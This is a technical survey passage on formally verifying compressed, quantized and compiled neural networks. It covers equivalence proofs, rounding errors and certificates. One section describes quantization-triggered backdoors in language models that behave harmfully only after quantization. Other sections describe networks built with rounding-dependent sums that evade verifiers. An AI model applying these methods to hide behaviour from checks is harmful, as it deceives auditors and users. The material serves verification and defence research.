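A template that covers many regions must allow for every neuron that can switch in any of them. If different neurons switch in different regions, the template leaves so many unresolved that the remaining proof is likely to fail. Das and colleagues found that the potential for reuse varies widely with the network, the training method and the property. Their tool, FastCert, estimates the benefit from a few sample regions and skips templates if they are unlikely to help. On average it was 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method. These experiments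 concern many questions about a single network, but the same limits should apply when the templates come from an earlier version of the network.

Branch-and-bound verifiers can reuse the record of how they split the problem for f. According to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), existing methods use this record to decide which splits are worth repeating for a network with the same architecture and similar weights. This suits quantization, but not distillation into a different architecture.

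The same problem arises without compression. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* considers self-driving cars, where engineers keep fine-tuning the perception networks. New examples can also enlarge D, and then even an unchanged network needs a proof for the added inputs.

### Compressing until the proof succeeds

A verifier can also help decide how far to compress. *CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) looks for the smallest number of bits per layer that preserves the class chosen by f. A search algorithm proposes a quantized network that agrees with f on a small set of inputs. A verifier then looks in given regions for an input on which the two networks disagree. If it finds one, that input is added to the set and the search starts again. LiNNA also uses counterexamples, but it responds to them by restoring neurons.

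Matos and colleagues chose one sample from each class and verified only the box around it, so the guarantee covers less than the phrase "formal guarantees of NN equivalence" suggests. For a network that distinguishes three species of iris, this means three boxes. The quantized network passed, yet accuracy fell from 93.33% to 83.33%. Both results are possible because the flowers it newly misclassified can all lie outside the boxes.

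For MNIST, the verifier succeeded only when five or ten of the 784 pixels could vary (four or ten, according to the paper's text). When all 784 could vary, it ran out of time on both networks, each of which had at most 35 hidden neurons.

Every successful run also finished in its first round, because the search alone had produced a network that passed verification. The verifier never found a counterexample, so the experiments don't show whether counterexamples help the search find a better network.

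### Controllers in a feedback loop

A controller's output affects its own later inputs. If g steers an aircraft slightly differently from f, the aircraft reaches a slightly different position, and from then on the two networks receive different inputs. ε-equivalence bounds the difference between their outputs only when they receive the same input, so the bound doesn't apply after the first step.

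Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, use a stronger condition, called (L, ε)-conformance. In this section L is a constant and not the number of layers. The condition requires

‖f(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ + ε

for all x and x′ in D. Setting x′ = x gives ε-equivalence. Conversely, if f and g are ε-equivalent and f has a Lipschitz constant Λ, they satisfy the condition with L = Λ, because

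‖f(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ + ‖f(x′) − g(x′)‖ ≤ Λ‖x − x′‖ + ε.

An existing bound on ε is therefore still useful. Habeeb and colleagues instead check the condition directly, with a merged network that takes x and x′ and returns the distance between the inputs and the distance between the outputs.

Suppose that the state of the controlled system changes from x to Ax + Bu at each step, where u is the controller's output. Let dₖ be the distance after k steps between the state reached with f and the state reached with g, starting from the same point. Then

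dₖ₊₁ ≤ ‖A‖dₖ + ‖B‖(L·dₖ + ε) = q·dₖ + ‖B‖ε, with q = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L.

Since d₀ = 0, adding up the errors gives

dₖ ≤ ‖B‖ε·(qᵏ − 1)/(q − 1),

or k‖B‖ε if q = 1. A safety proof for the system with f carries over if every state it can reach within k steps is further than this from the unsafe states. This is the slack rule again, with the accumulated drift in place of ε.

Habeeb and colleagues applied the bound to a simulated rocket landing with L = 1 and ε = 2. The state consists of height and speed, ‖A‖ is 1.001 and ‖B‖ is 0.1, so q is 1.101. After ten steps the bound is 3.20, and the simulated deviations were smaller. The bound grows by about 10% per step and reaches roughly 30,000 after 100 steps. The rocket starts at a height of 60 and would need 1,500 steps to reach the ground at its initial speed, so the bound becomes useless long before the rocket lands.

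If q is below 1, the drift cannot exceed ‖B‖ε/(1 − q), so one proof can cover a run of any length. In a second system, Habeeb and colleagues reduced ‖A‖ to 0.801, which makes q 0.901. The bound is 1.31 after ten steps and never rises above 2.02. But this system no longer describes a rocket, because its height shrinks by a fifth at every step even when its speed is zero.

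## From the verified network to the deployed one

Most of the proofs so far treat f and g as formulas over the real numbers, but a computer runs a program that only approximates the formula for g. If the program's output is always within ρ of g on D, and f and g are ε-equivalent on D, then the program's output is within ε + ρ of f on D. For an ordinary network, ρ is tiny. In the running example with 32-bit numbers, rounding shifts the reading at which the alarm first sounds by less than a millionth. But ρ depends on how the program does its arithmetic, and most proofs leave it out.

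### Rounding and the order of addition

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but just above that only the even ones. A computer that adds 1 to 2²⁴ therefore rounds the result back to 2²⁴, and

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0.

With 64-bit numbers, the same calculation gives the correct answer, 1. The order of operations matters too, because (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 is 1 even with 32-bit numbers.

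A neuron adds up many weighted inputs, and the order of addition varies with the software, the processor and the number of examples processed at once. Some processors can also fuse a multiplication with the following addition and round once instead of twice. With three significant decimal digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0 if the computer first rounds the product to 1.02, but 0.0001 if it rounds only at the end.

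Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point rounding errors to refute a verifier's proofs. The verifier, MIPVerify, is complete but relies on a floating-point solver. They darkened each of 32 MNIST digits and 32 CIFAR-10 photographs until MIPVerify could only just prove that no permitted small change to the image would alter its predicted class. They then took the permitted change that came closest to altering the class, added tiny random perturbations, and ran the resulting images on five PyTorch implementations of the same network. In 82 of the 320 pairings of image and implementation, they found a permitted change that did alter the class. Every implementation failed on both datasets, and one that uses a faster method with larger rounding errors failed on 32 of the 64 images.

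Jia and Rinard chose these images so that the proofs would hold only by a tiny margin. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the darkened ones, because its looser bounds kept it from wrongly certifying them. Jia and Rinard could still fool CROWN with a specially built network. They also warn against verifying a region of radius 0.1 and then claiming robustness only for 0.09999. A network can magnify a rounding error by any factor, so no fixed safety margin works for all networks.

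Szász and colleagues prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can fail even if it handles its own rounding correctly. Its bounds contain the exact result, but the deployed program may output a value outside them. For example, computing 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic requires no rounding, so interval arithmetic returns exactly 2. A program that starts with 2²⁴ and adds the ones one at a time loses each to rounding and outputs 0, which is outside the verifier's range.

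They hid sums of this kind in five versions of a digit classifier, so that a particular precision or order of addition triggered wrong answers. One version classified 98.11% of test digits correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another version's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics processor when it handled ten images at a time instead of one. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed the dependence on precision. All ten also missed one of the three versions that depended on order, although its wrong answers never appeared in the eight environments they tried. These networks contain weights chosen to cause wrong answers, so the results don't indicate how often ordinary networks fail. The results matter most to someone who relies on a proof to accept a network from an untrusted source.

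What can a verifier do? If the program always adds in the same known order, interval arithmetic gives valid bounds when it follows that order with the same precision and rounding rule. If the order is unknown, Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the smallest and largest possible results is NP-hard. However, a sound verifier doesn't need the exact extremes. A textbook result says that, whatever the order, the rounding error in a sum of n numbers t₁, ..., tₙ is at most about

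(n − 1)·u·(|t₁| + ... + |tₙ|),

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. For 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ this is about 6, so the verifier's range would run from −4 to 8 and include 0. For 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 10, it is only about 0.0006. A verifier could widen every neuron's range by this amount, plus a little for rounding the products. It would still have to know the precision, and the formula doesn't cover fast convolution methods that replace the sum with a different calculation.

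Jia and Rinard suggest using exact or conservative solvers, and ask that sound verifiers come with a statement of which implementations their results cover. They also describe a way to remove rounding errors altogether. If every neuron's output is a multiple of a step s, every weight is a multiple of a step t, and every bias is a multiple of s·t, then every exact weighted sum is also a multiple of s·t. As long as the computed sum is always wrong by less than half of s·t, rounding it to the nearest multiple of s·t recovers the exact sum.

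### Verifying integer arithmetic exactly

Some quantized networks run entirely on whole numbers. With F fractional bits, the program stores a number a as a whole number close to 2^F·a. In the version that Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) study in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, a neuron with stored inputs zⱼ, weights wⱼ and bias b outputs

clamp(b + trunc(2^(−F) · Σ wⱼzⱼ)).

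Here trunc drops the fractional part, and clamp limits the result to a range from 0 to a fixed maximum. Adding whole numbers in any order gives the same sum, provided no intermediate total is too large to store, so the formula describes the program exactly. But trunc makes the output jump in steps, which verifiers for ordinary ReLU networks don't model. Therefore, neither a proof nor a counterexample for the real-number network carries over to the quantized one.

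A proof for one number of bits doesn't carry over to another either. As bits are added, a rounded number can fall and then rise. Giacobbe and colleagues use the example of 5/16, which rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three. The running example has the same problem. Suppose we round only its weights and biases and require the alarm to sound at every reading of 0.96 or more. The weights 0.4 and 0.6 still add up to 1 after rounding, so only the rounding of 0.9 matters.

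| Fractional bits | 0.9 becomes | Alarm sounds from about | Requirement met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 | never | no |
| 3 or 4 | 0.875 | 0.932 | yes |
| 5 or 6 | 0.90625 | 0.9602 | no |
| 7 or 8 | 0.8984375 | 0.953 | yes |

A search for the smallest safe number of bits, such as CEG4N's, therefore can't assume that every larger number is safe. Robustness to attack can also alternate as the number of bits increases. Giacobbe and colleagues constructed a small network in which an attacker can change the predicted class of one input when the network uses two fractional bits, but not when it uses one or three.

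They verify the integer formula with an SMT solver that works on individual bits. On an MNIST classifier with 890 neurons and 6 to 10 bits, the solver took a median of 3 hours 41 minutes, and at most 16 hours, to find an attack. They had to arrange each long sum as a balanced tree, because the solver ran out of time on every problem above six bits when the sums were written in the usual way. Tools for real-number networks gave more wrong verdicts about the quantized versions as the number of bits fell. They also calculated, for a network that predicts exam grades, the largest possible gap between the grades predicted for two students who differ only in gender. This gap grew as the number of bits fell.

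In *QVIP*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) express each rounding step as linear conditions on whole numbers. Their tool was about a hundred times as fast as earlier ones on networks with 858 to 894 neurons, and could handle changes of up to 30 grey levels per pixel. They also found that more bits greatly improved robustness while accuracy stayed about the same. They used quantization-aware training, whereas Giacobbe and colleagues rounded the network after training. More bits can therefore improve robustness in practice, but they are not guaranteed to.

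The problem is also hard in theory. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, a technical report from 2020, proves that verification is PSPACE-hard when the property concerns individual bits. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones and probably harder.

QVIP and the solver method check one network at a time, but *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) bounds the difference between f and a fully quantized g. Like ReluDiff, it follows the difference through the layers, but it needs eighteen cases instead of nine because a quantized neuron can also reach its maximum. If the bounds are too loose, it passes the problem to a mixed-integer linear programming solver, which makes the method complete. In one small example with nine possible inputs, the largest difference between the networks is 0.067. It would be 0.044 if only the weights were rounded, so an analysis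 that ignored the rounding of neuron outputs would miss about a third of the error.

QEBVerif was tested on ACAS Xu and MNIST networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons and 4 to 10 bits. For classifiers, it bounds only the score of the class that f predicts at the centre of the region, which isn't enough to prove that g chooses the same class. QVIP and QEBVerif both use Gurobi, a floating-point solver that MIPVerify also uses. Both describe integer arithmetic exactly, but their proofs hold only if Gurobi's own rounding errors don't affect the result.

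### Behaviour that appears on quantization

Developers sometimes test f thoroughly, quantize it and release g without repeating the tests. The tests of f don't certify g, because many different networks round to the same g. With two fractional bits, every number between 0.875 and 1.125 becomes 1, so the running example rounds to the same g as a network with 1.1 in place of 0.9. In the running example, f sounds the alarm at x = 1, but g never does. A proof of ε-equivalence would let developers apply the test results for f to g, within the error ε, but no verifier can provide one for a large language model.

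An attacker can exploit the gap between the verified network and the deployed one. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) studied models that pass selected checks at 16 bits and behave harmfully after quantization. Two of the models translated military messages from English into Ukrainian. At 16 bits, neither swapped any of the words for friend and foe in the test messages. After quantization to eight or four bits, they swapped between 55.96% and 85.02% of those words.

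The study also tested two small language models that summarise political news. An automatic classifier rated the summaries on a scale from 0 to 1, and quantization shifted the average rating by 0.22 to 0.33 in the intended political direction. The study used the 16-bit rating only as a baseline, so it doesn't establish that these models were neutral before quantization.

These are single runs on models with about a billion parameters, and the military messages were synthetic. Quantization also lowered the translation models' scores on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 2 to 6 points, a drop that a strict quality check might have caught. An accuracy audit like Singh's could detect such a drop, but it wouldn't necessarily show which words had changed.

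Dardini and colleagues conclude that testing the exact quantized model would have exposed the behaviour in every experiment. That seems right for a model that swaps more than half of the relevant words, because comparing f and g on a few dozen messages would reveal the swaps. Rarer behaviour would take far more tests to detect, about 30,000 by the 3/n bound if it affected one input in 10,000.

Testing one quantized version of a network doesn't show how another will behave, even if both use the same number of bits. One translation model swapped 83.99% of the words under an 8-bit scheme, 46.33% under one 4-bit scheme and 5.12% under two others.

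### What signatures and rebuilds establish

Publishers can sign a model file cryptographically. The signature covers a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and lets users check who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't verify how the model behaves. The signed file may also differ from the one in use, because the developer often signs f while someone else produces and publishes g.

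One remedy is to rebuild g from f and compare the result with the published file bit by bit. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether this is possible for GGUF, a popular file format for running language models on personal computers. They studied 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data were available. But none recorded the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings used for quantization, so none met the study's standard for a rebuild. GGUF has no field for this information.

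Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four collections. With only the published information, they could reproduce one. After they supplied two missing details, they reproduced seven on one type of processor and five on another. The details were how many bits each part of the network used and whether the compiler fused multiplications with additions. Fusing affects the stored weights because the quantization program searches for the best scale for each block of weights, and a tiny rounding difference can change the result of the search.

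In a separate test of four quantization formats, turning off fused operations made the files identical on both types of processor. This did not detectably reduce quality in the one model where quality was measured. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 instead of 10.744. However, recomputing the calibration data from the same text and rebuilding one model with it changed 141 of the model's 335 weight arrays. A publisher therefore has to supply the original calibration file, not just the text used to compute it.

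If faithful rebuilds differ, a mismatch no longer proves tampering. Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million small, randomly placed edits to a model with 1.5 billion parameters could pass as ordinary variation between machines. An exact match rules out such edits, but it proves only that g is a faithful quantization of f, not that g is safe. The models in the study by Dardini and colleagues would pass an exact-match check, because their harmful behaviour comes from rounding f correctly.

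### Probabilistic checks of compiled networks

Even if a network's file stays the same, the compiler can change its results. Compilers such as TorchInductor and TensorRT merge and reorder the network's operations to make it faster, which changes the rounding. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how often this changes the predicted class.

Let p be the probability that the compiled and uncompiled networks choose different classes on an input drawn from a fixed distribution. The user picks a threshold θ and a slightly higher threshold θ′. ProCerDCL has three possible answers:

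- Yes: p is at most θ.
- No: p is greater than θ′.
- None: the evidence supports neither conclusion.

By default, the probability of a wrong "yes" is at most 1%, and so is that of a wrong "no". The guarantee requires independent samples and a program that always gives the same answer to the same input. ProCerDCL checks the results as the samples arrive and stops as soon as it can answer. Repeated checks would otherwise raise the probability of a wrong answer, so ProCerDCL uses confidence bounds that account for them.

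The main experiment used small random changes to 20 inputs from each of 21 tasks, with both compilers and θ = 0.001. Of the 840 checks, 817 gave "yes", 19 gave "none" and 4 gave "no". The median check took 13,312 samples, whereas a test with a fixed sample size and no disagreements would need about 4,600 for the same confidence. Since each check has a 1% risk of a wrong "yes", the expected number of wrong acceptances could be as high as eight. As Li and colleagues point out, acceptance doesn't show that the networks agree on every input.

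They also tested two known compiler bugs, using 30 inputs for each. The first changed 52 of 10,000 predictions on ordinary test images, and ProCerDCL rejected the compiled network around all 30 inputs. The second changed 1,942 of 10,000 predictions, but ProCerDCL rejected the network around only 21 inputs, accepted it around three and was inconclusive for six. The second bug changes more predictions overall but hardly affects some inputs, so the verdict depends on which inputs the tester chooses. Ordinary tests would easily catch both bugs.

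Random changes are more useful for subtler faults. When the researchers altered one layer's weights by 20%, only one of 1,000 ordinary predictions changed, but ProCerDCL rejected the network in the regions around 16 of 30 inputs. When they altered the weights by 2%, no ordinary prediction changed. The rate of disagreement under random changes rose by half but mostly stayed below θ, so ProCerDCL still accepted the network in 26 regions.

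Batch size made a small difference here too. With TensorRT, running inputs one at a time instead of in batches of 256 changed 4 of a digit classifier's 25,088 decisions. A "yes" therefore applies only to the batch size used in the test.

### What a certificate must name

A certificate for a deployed network has to identify the program it covers as well as the property it guarantees. It should name:

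- the file, by a hash of the quantized weights and of any other component that affects the output, such as the tokenizer that splits text into tokens
- the arithmetic, including the number format for weights, neuron outputs and running totals, the rounding rule, and the order of addition or a statement that any order is allowed
- the compiler, with its version and settings
- the hardware, together with the batch size if it affects the result.

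Some of these entries can be broad. A floating-point proof that allows for every order of addition can cover many compilers and processors. A proof about integer arithmetic can cover any machine that follows the stated rules and can hold the running totals without overflow. A sampled result covers only the configuration that produced the samples.
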